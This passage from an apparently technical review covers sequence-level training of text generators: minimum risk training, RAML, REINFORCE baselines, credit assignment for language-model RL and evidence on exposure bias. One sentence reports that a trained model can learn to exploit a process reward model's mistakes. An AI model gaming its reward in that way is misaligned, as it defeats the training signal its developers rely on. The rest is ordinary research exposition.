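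$$-\nabla_\theta \tilde{\mathcal{R}} = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Candidates that beat the set's average become more likely and the others become less likely, so the set supplies its own baseline.

Shen and colleagues illustrated the objective with three candidates and four possible models. The rewards below are the negatives of their losses.

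| Candidate | Reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $y_3$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

Model 1 assigns the highest probability to the worst candidate and has the highest risk. With $\alpha = 1$, its average reward is 0.5, so the weights on the three log-probability gradients are $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ for $y_1$, $0.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.10$ for $y_2$ and zero for $y_3$. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the candidates count almost equally, the average rises to 0.6, and the update also lowers the probability of $y_3$.

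Models 3 and 4 both rank the candidates correctly, but Model 4 has a lower risk because it assigns more probability to $y_1$. The lowest possible risk is −1.0, reached by a model that always produces $y_1$. The objective therefore favours concentrating probability on the best output, even when the ranking is already correct.

### Large gains in Chinese–English

| Translation | Test set | Maximum likelihood | Minimum risk | Gain in BLEU |
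|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | NIST 2002 (smallest gain) | 35.13 | 40.36 | 5.23 |
| Chinese–English | NIST 2003 (largest gain) | 33.73 | 40.93 | 7.20 |
| English–French | WMT 2014 | 29.88 | 31.30 | 1.42 |
| English–German | WMT 2014 | 16.45 | 18.02 | 1.57 |

Shen and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why Chinese–English gained so much more. Its sentences had four reference translations each, while the other pairs had one, and Chinese and English differ more in structure than the languages in the other pairs. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

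For Chinese–English, training on BLEU also improved the translation edit rate by up to 8.32 points. This rate measures how much editing would turn an output into a reference. Training on the edit rate, however, slightly lowered BLEU on the validation set, from 30.48 to 30.14.

Two people also compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred minimum risk training for 54 sentences and maximum likelihood for 22, with 24 ties. The other preferred minimum risk training for 53 and maximum likelihood for 25, with 22 ties. The test was small, but the margin is too wide to be plausibly due to chance. It covered only the language pair with the largest BLEU gains, so it doesn't show whether readers would have noticed the gains of about 1.5 points in French and German.

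### A counterexample to the objective

The set $S$ is only a sample, and rescaling probabilities within it changes what training optimises. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved this with a model that has three possible outputs and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
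|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $\theta$ | 1 |
| $b$ | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| $c$ | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. Suppose each update samples two outputs and uses $\alpha = 1$. If the two are the same, $Q$ gives that output all the weight whatever $\theta$ is, so there is no update. The update averaged over all possible pairs is still positive at $\theta = 0.25$ and falls to zero near 0.295, where the method settles if the learning rate is small enough. The method's own average score, $\mathbb{E}[-\tilde{\mathcal{R}}]$, is highest near 0.32, but the method stops short of that because each update ignores how $\theta$ affects which pairs are sampled.

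The error comes from probability that moves to outputs outside the sample. Raising $\theta$ takes probability from $c$ and gives it to both $a$ and the worthless $b$. When the sample contains only $a$ and $c$, the rescaled score includes the increase in $a$'s probability relative to $c$'s, but not the probability that $b$ gained from $c$.

In this example, the method loses only 0.4% of the achievable expected reward, settling at about 0.5605 when the optimum is 0.5625. Choshen and colleagues note that a different parametrisation could put the two points arbitrarily far apart, but the distributions would be the same, and so would the lost reward. The example also depends on a model that cannot make $a$ more likely without making $b$ more likely too. A model that could set each probability freely would do best under either objective by always producing $a$. The proof shows that minimum risk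 training is not guaranteed to maximise expected reward, but it doesn't show that real translation systems lost much as a result. Choshen and colleagues thought that the rescaling might even speed up learning, because outputs outside the sample don't lose probability whenever a sampled one gains.

Leakage did cause practical problems in a related setting. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, found that adding the reference to the candidates, as Shen and colleagues did, could destabilise training, so they left it out. Because only relative probabilities within the set matter, a model can improve its score by making all of its own candidates improbable, as long as the reference stays slightly more probable. The lost probability goes to unscored texts, and the next candidates are worse.

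### From likelihood to reinforcement learning

Reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), the method Norouzi and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses a reward without sampling from the model at all. It draws an altered version of the reference from

$$q(y \mid y^*) \propto e^{r(y, y^*)/\tau}$$

and then trains on the altered text with ordinary maximum likelihood. The reward is the negative of the number of edits, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the samples stray. At $\tau = 0$ the method is teacher forcing. For a sequence of 20 symbols at $\tau = 0.9$, nearly every target contains errors, often five to nine of them. Because the samples come from a fixed distribution, RAML can start from a random model, which REINFORCE could not.

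In speech recognition, RAML cut the error rate from 22.18% to 19.89%, averaged over four runs. In English–French translation, it raised average BLEU from 36.50 to 36.91. The translation result is weak evidence about the complaint that maximum likelihood treats all wrong outputs as equally wrong, because the reward counted only how many words differed from the reference. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered the reward as much as replacing it with gibberish. The translation gain may have come mostly from noise that kept the model from becoming overconfident.

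Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, placed these methods on a single line. In their account, each method repeatedly draws texts from a distribution $q$ and raises their log-probability. The distribution depends on a reward $R$ and two weights, here called $\rho$ and $\tau$:

$$q(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\rho \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + R(y, y^*)}{\rho + \tau}\right)$$

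| Method | Reward $R$ | $\rho$ | $\tau$ | Where the training texts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 for the reference, $-\infty$ for anything else | near 0 | 1 | The reference |
| Data noising | Finite only for permitted random changes | near 0 | 1 | The reference with random changes |
| RAML | The task metric | near 0 | 1 | Texts near the reference |
| Softmax policy gradient | The task metric | 1 | 0 | The model's texts, reweighted by reward |

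In this view, maximum likelihood is RL with a reward so strict that the model learns only from the reference text. Methods further down the table train the model on a wider range of texts, but good ones are harder to find.

Ordinary policy gradient is an approximation to the last row. There $q(y) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^R$ over the model's outputs. Since $\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla \log p_\theta] = 0$, one may subtract 1 from the weight on each output, and for small rewards this gives:

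$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\nabla \log p_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{e^{R}}{Z} - 1\right)\nabla \log p_\theta\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[R])\, \nabla \log p_\theta\big]$$

This is REINFORCE with the average reward as its baseline. MIXER moves along the line as training proceeds, and Tan and colleagues recovered MIXER with some approximations. They did not place minimum risk training on the line. Minimum risk training is near the RL end because its candidates come mostly from the model, but the formula doesn't include its rescaling within the candidate set.

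They also proposed their own method, which starts with maximum likelihood and gradually mixes in words chosen by the reward or by the model. They compared it with the others, running each method five times. In their table, self-critical training is a form of REINFORCE.

| Method | German–English translation (BLEU) | Summarization (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 31.99 ± 0.17 | 16.39 ± 0.16 |
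| Scheduled sampling | 32.13 ± 0.14 | 16.79 ± 0.22 |
| Self-critical training | 32.23 ± 0.15 | 16.84 ± 0.26 |
| RAML | 32.51 ± 0.37 | 16.69 ± 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 33.35 ± 0.08 | 16.99 ± 0.17 |

These results look different from those of 2015. In translation, scheduled sampling gained 0.14 points and self-critical training gained 0.24, whereas Ranzato and colleagues found gains of 2.38 for scheduled sampling and 2.99 for MIXER. In summarization, scheduled sampling now helped, and by almost as much as RL. The stronger system did not show the split that the earlier table suggested, in which prefixes matter most in translation and the loss matters most in summarization.

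Researchers have since drawn similar lines for large language models. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the gradients of SFT and RL in one form:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \nabla \pi_\theta$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, $\hat{A}$ is the credit for the output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability used for rescaling, and the first factor switches off unstable updates. With $\hat{A} = 1$ and the model's own probability as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the formula becomes $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is the teacher-forcing gradient when the output is a human text. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) treats SFT, RL and on-policy distillation as supervised learning on weighted data, but cautions that this does not make them identical. Experiments are needed to find out which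 of the differences shown by such formulas matter.

### Seven losses on one task

Edunov and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on German–English translation. They trained one model with two word-level losses and five sequence-level losses, and mixed each sequence-level loss with a word-level one. The model produced 16 candidates for each source sentence by beam search.

| Loss | What training does | BLEU |
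|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Ordinary teacher forcing | 31.78 |
| Label smoothing | Teacher forcing, with a little of the target probability spread over all words | 32.23 |
| Sequence likelihood | Raises the candidate with the best BLEU relative to the others | 32.68 |
| Expected risk | Weights every candidate by its BLEU | 32.84 |
| Max-margin | Separates the best candidate from the one the model scores highest | 32.55 |
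| Multi-margin | Separates the best candidate from all the others | 32.59 |
| Softmax-margin | Sequence likelihood with an extra penalty for poor candidates | 32.71 |

The standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.10. The results for the five sequence-level losses were within 0.29 points of each other, so the exact formula mattered little. Label smoothing, which uses neither a reward nor words generated by the model, accounted for 0.45 points of the 1.06-point improvement from ordinary teacher forcing to the best result.

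They also tested whether the candidates had to be regenerated as the model changed. With five candidates per sentence, the label-smoothed model scored 32.21. Risk training raised this to 32.44 with candidates generated once, before training began, and to 32.85 with new ones generated at every step. The loss and the metric were the same in both cases, so almost two-thirds of the gain depended on using text from the current model. This early comparison of on-policy and off-policy training favoured on-policy training, although generating candidates in advance allowed 26 times as much data to be processed in the same time.

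Teacher forcing remained useful to the end. Risk training alone reached 32.45, compared with 32.85 when mixed with the word-level loss.

The gains shrank as the systems improved. The scores below all come from the same collection of translated talks, though the researchers prepared the data differently.

| Study | Model and method | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | Recurrent, MIXER | 17.74 | 20.73 | 2.99 |
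| Edunov and colleagues | Recurrent, risk | 23.93 | 26.68 | 2.75 |
| Edunov and colleagues | Convolutional, risk | 32.23 | 32.84 | 0.61 |
| Tan and colleagues | Transformer, self-critical | 31.99 | 32.23 | 0.24 |

Other language pairs fit the pattern. On English–French, Edunov and colleagues gained 0.37 points over a model that already scored 40.58, and 0.20 over a better one. Wu and colleagues trained a Chinese–English transformer on about 24 million sentence pairs, roughly nine times as many as Shen and colleagues had, and REINFORCE raised its score from 24.29 to 24.70. The test sets differ, but that gain of 0.41 points is far smaller than the seven points Shen and colleagues gained. Better models and more data seem to have removed most of the faults that sequence-level training used to correct. If exposure bias did real harm, it would be one of those faults, since a model that makes fewer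 mistakes produces fewer bad prefixes. But overfitting and a poorly chosen loss would be among them too.

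## How did these methods decide which words earned the reward?

Plain REINFORCE gives every word of an output the same credit. Researchers first tried to make that credit less noisy, then to divide it among the words. Reducing the noise helped the recurrent networks of 2016 but did almost nothing for a strong transformer in 2018, and dividing the credit had mixed results. Researchers have since returned to both ideas in RL for large language models, whose outputs are much longer.

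### Credit for words that made no difference

Suppose a model is translating "Sie schloss die Tür leise". For the verb it picks "closed" or "shut" with equal probability, and both are right. For the last word it picks "quietly" or "loudly" with equal probability, and only "quietly" is right. It is almost certain of every other word. A correct translation earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training samples two sentences:

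- "She closed the door quietly" (reward 1)
- "She shut the door loudly" (reward 0)

With the mean reward of 0.5 as the baseline, every word of the first sentence gets a weight of +0.5 and every word of the second gets −0.5. This correctly makes "quietly" more likely relative to "loudly", but it favors "closed" over "shut" just as much, although the choice of verb made no difference to the reward. The two updates to "She" cancel because it comes first in both sentences.

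The updates to the verbs tend to cancel over many samples. But a training run has a limited number of samples, and if two verbs earn the same reward, the reward does not correct an imbalance between them. Their probabilities can drift until the model nearly always writes one of them.

*OPPO* (2026), which proposes a way to divide credit in reasoning tasks, gives a definition of ideal credit. The value $V_t$ of a prefix is the average reward the model would earn if it finished the text from there. A token's credit is the change in value it causes, and these changes add up to the reward minus the value at the start:

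$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = r(y) - V_1$$

For the first sentence, three ways of assigning credit compare as follows:

| | She | closed | the | door | quietly | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after this token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward minus the mean | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reward minus the value before this token | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
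| Change in value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The noise from uniform credit grows with length. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$. After any prefix $g_t$ averages to zero, so the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. With the baseline fixed at 0.5, the squared weight is always 0.25, and the expected squared size of an update is:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|(r-0.5)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big\|^2 = 0.25\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2$$

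Every harmless choice, such as the one between "closed" and "shut", adds a term to this sum without changing the average update. Ten such choices produce ten times the variance of one, so averaging it down to the same level takes about ten times as many samples.

### Baselines for the whole output

MIXER's baseline was a linear function of the network's internal state $h_t$ after reading the prefix. Ranzato and colleagues fitted it to the rewards that the model's samples earned:

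$$\text{weight on word } t = r(y) - b_t, \qquad b_t = u^\top h_t + c, \qquad \text{fitted by minimising } (b_t - r(y))^2$$

With a perfect fit, $b_t$ would equal the value of the prefix, and the weights would be those in the third row of the table. The end marker would get no credit, because success was already certain by then, but the words before "quietly" would still share its credit.

Self-critical training dispenses with the fitted function. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the reward of the model's own greedy output $\hat{y}$ as the baseline:

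$$\text{weight on every word} = r(y) - r(\hat{y})$$

Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the model would produce in use. The CIDEr scores below compare the baselines on a simple captioning model and on one with an attention mechanism, which lets the model focus on parts of the image.

| Training | Simple model | Attention model, mean of four runs |
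|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 90.9 | |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 101.9 | 110.4 ± 0.5 |
| REINFORCE, learned baseline | 104.9 | 113.2 ± 0.2 |
| REINFORCE, greedy baseline | 106.3 | 113.8 ± 0.3 |

In the simple model, REINFORCE without a baseline accounted for 11.0 of the 15.4 points gained over teacher forcing. Adding a baseline gained about three more points, and the greedy baseline beat the learned one by only 0.6 points in the repeated runs. During the first epoch, the greedy baseline made the gradient much noisier because most samples scored well below the greedy caption.

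ReMax, a method for large language models, uses the same formula. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy response from the reward of the sampled one.

Minimum risk training didn't need a separate baseline either, since it compared each candidate with the average of about 100 others. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, applied a similar comparison to REINFORCE. He sampled $K$ captions for each image and used the mean reward of the other $K-1$ as the baseline for each:

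$$r(y_k) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(y_j) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\big(r(y_k) - \bar{r}\big)$$

As the right-hand side shows, leaving out a caption's own reward only rescales its distance from the group mean $\bar{r}$. With five captions per image, this baseline gave less noisy gradients than the greedy one and raised a transformer's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6. On another model, it scored higher with all five random seeds, but by only 0.6 points on average. With a single other sample as the baseline, CIDEr fell from 122.7 to 122.1, presumably because one sample's reward is a poor estimate of the average.

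*Back to Basics* (2024) applied the same formula to language models under the name RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). The paper credits the formula to 2019 work by Kool and colleagues, while Luo had credited Mnih and Rezende (2016), so it may not have reached language models through captioning. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), RLOO is attractive in practice because, unlike PPO, it doesn't have to keep a second network in memory.

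GRPO also compares each response with its group, but divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3 and a correct answer gets a weight of $0.9/0.3 = 3$. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, the weight is 0.33. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, there is no update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO and RLOO as closely related, differing in practice mainly in how they apply the KL penalty and whether they clip large updates.

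Every formula from the greedy baseline to GRPO gives all the words in an output the same number, and the formulas differ only in how they calculate it. Even that difference may matter little for a strong model. When Wu and colleagues added a learned baseline to REINFORCE on transformers, BLEU went from 27.23 to 27.25 for English–German, from 34.47 to 34.43 for English–Chinese, and from 24.72 to 24.73 for Chinese–English. They suspected that their models put most of their probability on a few similar translations, so one sample was already representative. In the example above, that would mean fewer undecided words and so less noise.

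### Valuing an unfinished sentence

A more direct way to find out what a word contributed is to finish the sentence several times and see how well it turns out. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, objected that MIXER implicitly gave each word the reward of the whole caption. After each sampled word they had the model write $K$ completions, and they averaged the rewards:

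$$\hat{Q}(y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(y_{\le t},\, \tilde{y}^{(k)}_{>t}\big), \qquad \text{weight on word } t = \hat{Q}(y_{\le t}) - b_t$$

They took the idea from *SeqGAN* (2016), where the reward came from a second network trained to distinguish generated text from human text. In the translation example, about half the completions of "She closed" would be correct, as would about half the completions of "She shut", so on average neither verb gets credit. Some noise remains because three completions can never average exactly 0.5.

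Liu and colleagues trained on a weighted mix of captioning metrics. On the official test set, their method reached a CIDEr score of 1.013, compared with 0.947 for teacher forcing and 0.924 for MIXER. But MIXER reached 0.991 once they tuned it and switched it to the optimiser their own method used. The optimiser and tuning therefore raised the score about three times as much as the completions did. The completions did make training faster and steadier. MIXER's score was the best of ten runs, while theirs came from one run, and repeated runs gave similar results. They thought MIXER nearly caught up because its learned baseline improved over time.

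VinePPO applies this idea to reasoning. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, it replaces PPO's value network with the average reward of $K$ continuations from a prefix, and it beat the PPO versions it was compared with on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of maths problems. The drawback is the amount of computation. Three completions per word means 30 short texts for a ten-word caption, but three per token would mean 6,000 continuations, many of them long, for a 2,000-token answer.

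Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to predict these values without writing any completions. The critic reads the reference translation and the prefix, and it predicts a value $\hat{Q}(a)$ for every word $a$ in the vocabulary. The translation model, called the actor, then follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} \hat{Q}(a;\, y_{<t}, y^*)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

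The inner sum includes words the model didn't sample, so the actor learns about "loudly" even when it has written "quietly". Bahdanau and colleagues compared the critic to the expert in DAgger. Scheduled sampling had no such expert. But the critic has to be trained too, and its estimates are unreliable at first.

To train it, they divided the reward into steps. Each word earned the change in the sentence's score when it was added, $r_t = r(y_{\le t}) - r(y_{<t})$. The critic's target for a word was this immediate reward plus its own average prediction for the next word:

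$$q_t = r_t + \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \hat{Q}(a;\, y_{\le t}, y^*)$$

These targets move as the critic learns, so Bahdanau and colleagues computed them with a slowly updated copy of the critic. Training failed completely when the copy's updates weren't slowed down. They also had to penalise the critic for giving extreme values to rare words.

They compared actor-critic training with two versions of REINFORCE. One used MIXER's linear baseline, and the other used the critic only as a baseline, so each word still shared the credit for everything that came after it. All scores are in BLEU. For both RL methods in the English–French columns, training also included the teacher-forcing loss.

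| Training | German–English, greedy | German–English, beam | English–French, greedy | English–French, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 19.33 | 21.46 | 29.33 | 30.71 |
| REINFORCE, linear baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 | | |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 | 29.83 | 30.37 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 | 30.85 | 31.13 |

The method with coarser credit scored higher on German–English, which had about 153,000 sentence pairs, but actor-critic training scored about a point higher on English–French, which had more than 12 million. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that training on generated words slowed progress on the training data but improved results on held-out data, especially with REINFORCE. On a small dataset, a noisier method can therefore score better simply because it overfits less.

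To rule out overfitting, they also trained models to correct misspelled text, using each example only once. Actor-critic training made fewer errors than REINFORCE with the critic in three of four settings. Its advantage was larger for strings of 30 characters (0.85 and 0.60 percentage points) than for strings of 10 (0.58 and −0.05), as expected if noise grows with length. But this pattern disappeared when both methods also used the teacher-forcing loss, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

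Wu and colleagues later tested the stepwise reward by itself on transformers. They weighted each word by the score still to be gained from that point on, rather than by the score of the whole sentence. This raised BLEU by 0.01 or 0.02 in all three translation tasks.

PPO's value network is similar to this critic in that it predicts the eventual reward from a prefix, but it usually doesn't see a correct answer. Process reward models resemble the stepwise reward because they grade each step of a solution, but they are separate networks, and their grades come from learned judgements rather than from BLEU on a partial sentence. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) notes that they need large amounts of annotation and that the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

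### Does finer credit help large language models?

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, but the resulting updates are very uneven. In the gradient that Ranzato and colleagues derived, a sampled token's score before normalisation changes in proportion to one minus the token's probability. The change for a token with a probability of 0.5 is therefore 500 times as large as for one with a probability of 0.999. Most tokens in a fluent answer are nearly certain, so their scores hardly change.

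Several research groups have found that a small fraction of tokens dominates the gradient updates, according to a summary in *Not only where, But when* (2026). Comparisons of models before and after RL also found the changes concentrated in few tokens. Much recent work on credit assignment therefore focuses on high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads its probability over several options.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest gains. Its method, MCPO, gives more credit to tokens where the two most likely options had similar probabilities, while keeping the average credit per answer the same as in GRPO. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 2,048 maths problems and tested it on six sets of competition problems. MCPO beat GRPO with all five data seeds, by an average of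 6.55 percentage points of accuracy (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0). With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was 4.75 points across three seeds.

MCPO also seems to have changed what the model learned. Its lead grew to 13.8 points on pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. But its answers were two to three times as long as GRPO's, and runs with longer answers scored higher. The experiments don't separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of longer answers, so they can't show that MCPO credited the right tokens.

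MCPO may not have credited the words that earned the reward, because a model can be undecided about a token that has little effect on the reward. In the translation example, the model was equally undecided about the verb and the adverb, so MCPO would give "closed" as much credit as "quietly". *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that judge a token's importance only from signals inside the model. The paper illustrates its own method with a correct solution in which the decisive counting and subtraction steps get more credit, but an illustration can't show that the model learned more as a result.

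The case for dividing credit is more straightforward when there are several rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that an automatic check often concerns only a small part of a response. If a model writes a database query inside formatting tags, a reward for correct tags does not depend on the query, yet GRPO applies the combined reward to every token. The paper's method gives the format reward mostly to the tags and the reward for a working query mostly to the query.

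*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite position. Theory partly supports this. Giving every token the same credit, with a valid baseline, produces the right update on average, and so does using an exact value for every prefix. With enough samples and small enough steps, both methods would train the same model, and finer credit would only get there sooner. MCPO's weights, however, change the average update, so it could lead to a different model, for better or worse. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), a paper on token updates, still described the division of rewards among tokens as underexplored.

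### Can credit assignment explain what RL does?

Coarse credit can explain some incidental changes in style. If a model's successful samples happen to begin more formally than its failed ones, training makes the formal opening more likely, even if it did nothing to produce the right answer. As with "closed" and "shut", nothing in the reward reverses the change. But this drift is random, so another run could just as easily make the model less formal.

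A change that goes the same way in every run needs another cause. If longer answers are right more often, or the reward favours them, answers will get longer even if credit is assigned perfectly. Clipping and rescaling can also bias the updates in a consistent direction. In the MCPO results, answers became much longer when the credit was less uniform, which is evidence against coarse credit as the only cause of length changes. However, extra credit for undecided tokens may itself encourage longer answers.

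Credit assignment is a much weaker explanation for any advantage of RL over SFT, because SFT avoids the problem by having a target for every word. SFT also teaches incidental features more reliably than RL does. If the demonstrations always use "closed", each one pushes the model toward that word.

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per sampled answer. A reference text provides about 5.6 bits per word to a model with a perplexity of 50, like the one Ranzato and colleagues reported, or about 140 bits for a 25-word sentence. Much of that information concerns choices that don't matter, such as the verb in the example, but SFT doesn't have to infer from a single number which word was wrong, as RL does. Better credit assignment can reduce this handicap, but any advantage RL has over SFT must come from something else, such as the prefixes it trains on or its ability to make bad answers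 less likely.

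## Was exposure bias ever shown to make generated text worse?

The prefixes RL trains on can explain its advantage only if training on reference prefixes did some harm. Papers on exposure bias often treat three claims as one: that a teacher-forced model meets unfamiliar prefixes in use, that its output is worse as a result, and that the damage grows as the text gets longer. Nobody disputes the first claim. On the second, experiments from 2018 to 2022 found almost no harm when a model sampled text similar to its training data. They found more when a translation system received unfamiliar material, and when a small language model always chose the most likely next word. The evidence that the harm grows with length is weaker, because most of the results have other explanations.

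### Swapping in human prefixes

If a model's own words make a bad prefix, replacing them with human words should improve whatever the model writes next. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, tested this on a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 words of an article. The next $l$ words came either from the article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more words, and the researchers scored only those. Their measure is a ratio:

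$$\text{EB-M}(l) = \frac{\text{score of the continuation after } l \text{ human words}}{\text{score of the continuation after } l \text{ model words}}$$

The score is BLEU or a similar metric, calculated against 10,000 human passages so that the continuation doesn't have to match any particular one. A ratio above 1 means that the model's own words made the continuation worse.

This measure has weaknesses, which the researchers pointed out. It ignores whether the continuation fits the prefix, and even after a human prefix, most of the 20 scored words follow some of the model's own. They therefore added a measure that looks only at the next word. It compares the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ with the true ones $q$, using a divergence $D$:

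$$\text{EB-C}(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{model prefixes}}\,[D(p_\theta, q)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{human prefixes}}\,[D(p_\theta, q)]}$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so the researchers replaced it with text generated by a 16-layer transformer, whose probabilities they could compute. They trained a 4-layer transformer on that text and compared the two models.

| Prefix compared with the original text | What the ratio measures | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 100 words |
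|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own words | BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Model's own words | Diversity | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| Original words, shuffled | BLEU | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Model's own words | Next-word divergence | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Original words, shuffled | Next-word divergence | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

The BLEU ratios for the model's own words are indistinguishable from 1. BLEU is not very sensitive here, since even a shuffled prefix lowered it by only 6% to 11%, but the far more sensitive next-word measure shows much the same result. At 20 words, the average divergence was 0.102 after original prefixes, 0.104 after the model's and 0.194 after shuffled ones, so the model's own words did about 2% as much harm as shuffling. The harm did not grow with length either, except perhaps in diversity, where it rose to 1%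 after 100 words.

Human ratings gave similar results. Crowd workers rated 250 continuations for each setting on a scale from 0 to 5, judging quality before they saw the preceding text. Human prefixes raised quality by only 0.02 to 0.04 points. They raised consistency with the preceding text by 0.11 to 0.13 points, and this gap again did not grow between 20 and 60 words. The consistency comparison is slightly biased against the model, because muddled passages are hard to continue consistently.

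### Why the harm might be small

He and colleagues constructed a model that does badly on their test, and it shows that exposure bias requires a model to predict worse after the text it overproduces. Suppose human texts are two symbols long, and AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common. The model starts with A 90% of the time. After A it writes A again 90% of the time, when 50% would be right, and after B it is perfect. Its error (measured as total variation distance) is therefore 0.4 after A and zero after B. Human texts start with A half the time, so the average error on them is 0.2. The model's own texts start with A 90% of the time, so the average error on them is 0.36, and the ratio is 1.8.

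This model is worst at continuing the prefix it writes most often. Teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model. A model normally writes A often because A was common in its training data, so it was also trained on many continuations of A.

The researchers also found that models can recover from bad prefixes. After 120 shuffled words from an article about an air force officer, the transformer wrote a grammatical passage about wing commanders. After 120 random words, it drifted to an unrelated subject but still wrote recognisable English. When the researchers let the model write for a while before they started scoring, the damage from a corrupted prefix shrank as this gap got longer, whereas compounding errors should have made it grow.

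In this experiment, though, recovery means returning to text that reads well. That is enough for an encyclopedia article with no fixed content, but not for a translation, which must also keep the meaning of the source.

A good ratio also doesn't imply good text. A model that ignores all previous words would score a perfect 1. ScratchGAN, a generator trained without teacher forcing, mostly scored below 1, meaning it did better after its own words than after real ones. Its text was still worse overall than a teacher-forced model's.

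### Exposure bias as poor generalization

The argument from practice is incomplete. A common two-word opening may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, but a particular 100-word prefix almost certainly never appears there, whether a person or the model wrote it. In use, the model must therefore generalize from the prefixes it was trained on to new ones.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that exposure bias is just a failure to generalize. Training uses human prefixes simply because of the chain rule, and a flexible enough model trained this way can match the distribution of its training data. If the model then writes badly, it has generalized badly by some standard other than likelihood, which researchers usually leave unstated. On this view, scheduled sampling and RAML are regularizers that help by exposing the model to varied prefixes, and the variation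 need not come from the model's own mistakes.

Some results from earlier sections fit Schmidt's proposal. Random words produced part of scheduled sampling's gain in captioning, and label smoothing, which involves no generated text, produced almost half of the gain in Edunov and colleagues' comparison. But the proposal is hard to refute, since one can describe nearly any failure on new inputs as poor generalization. It is most useful for raising the practical question of whether training on the model's own text does anything that more data or ordinary noise would not.

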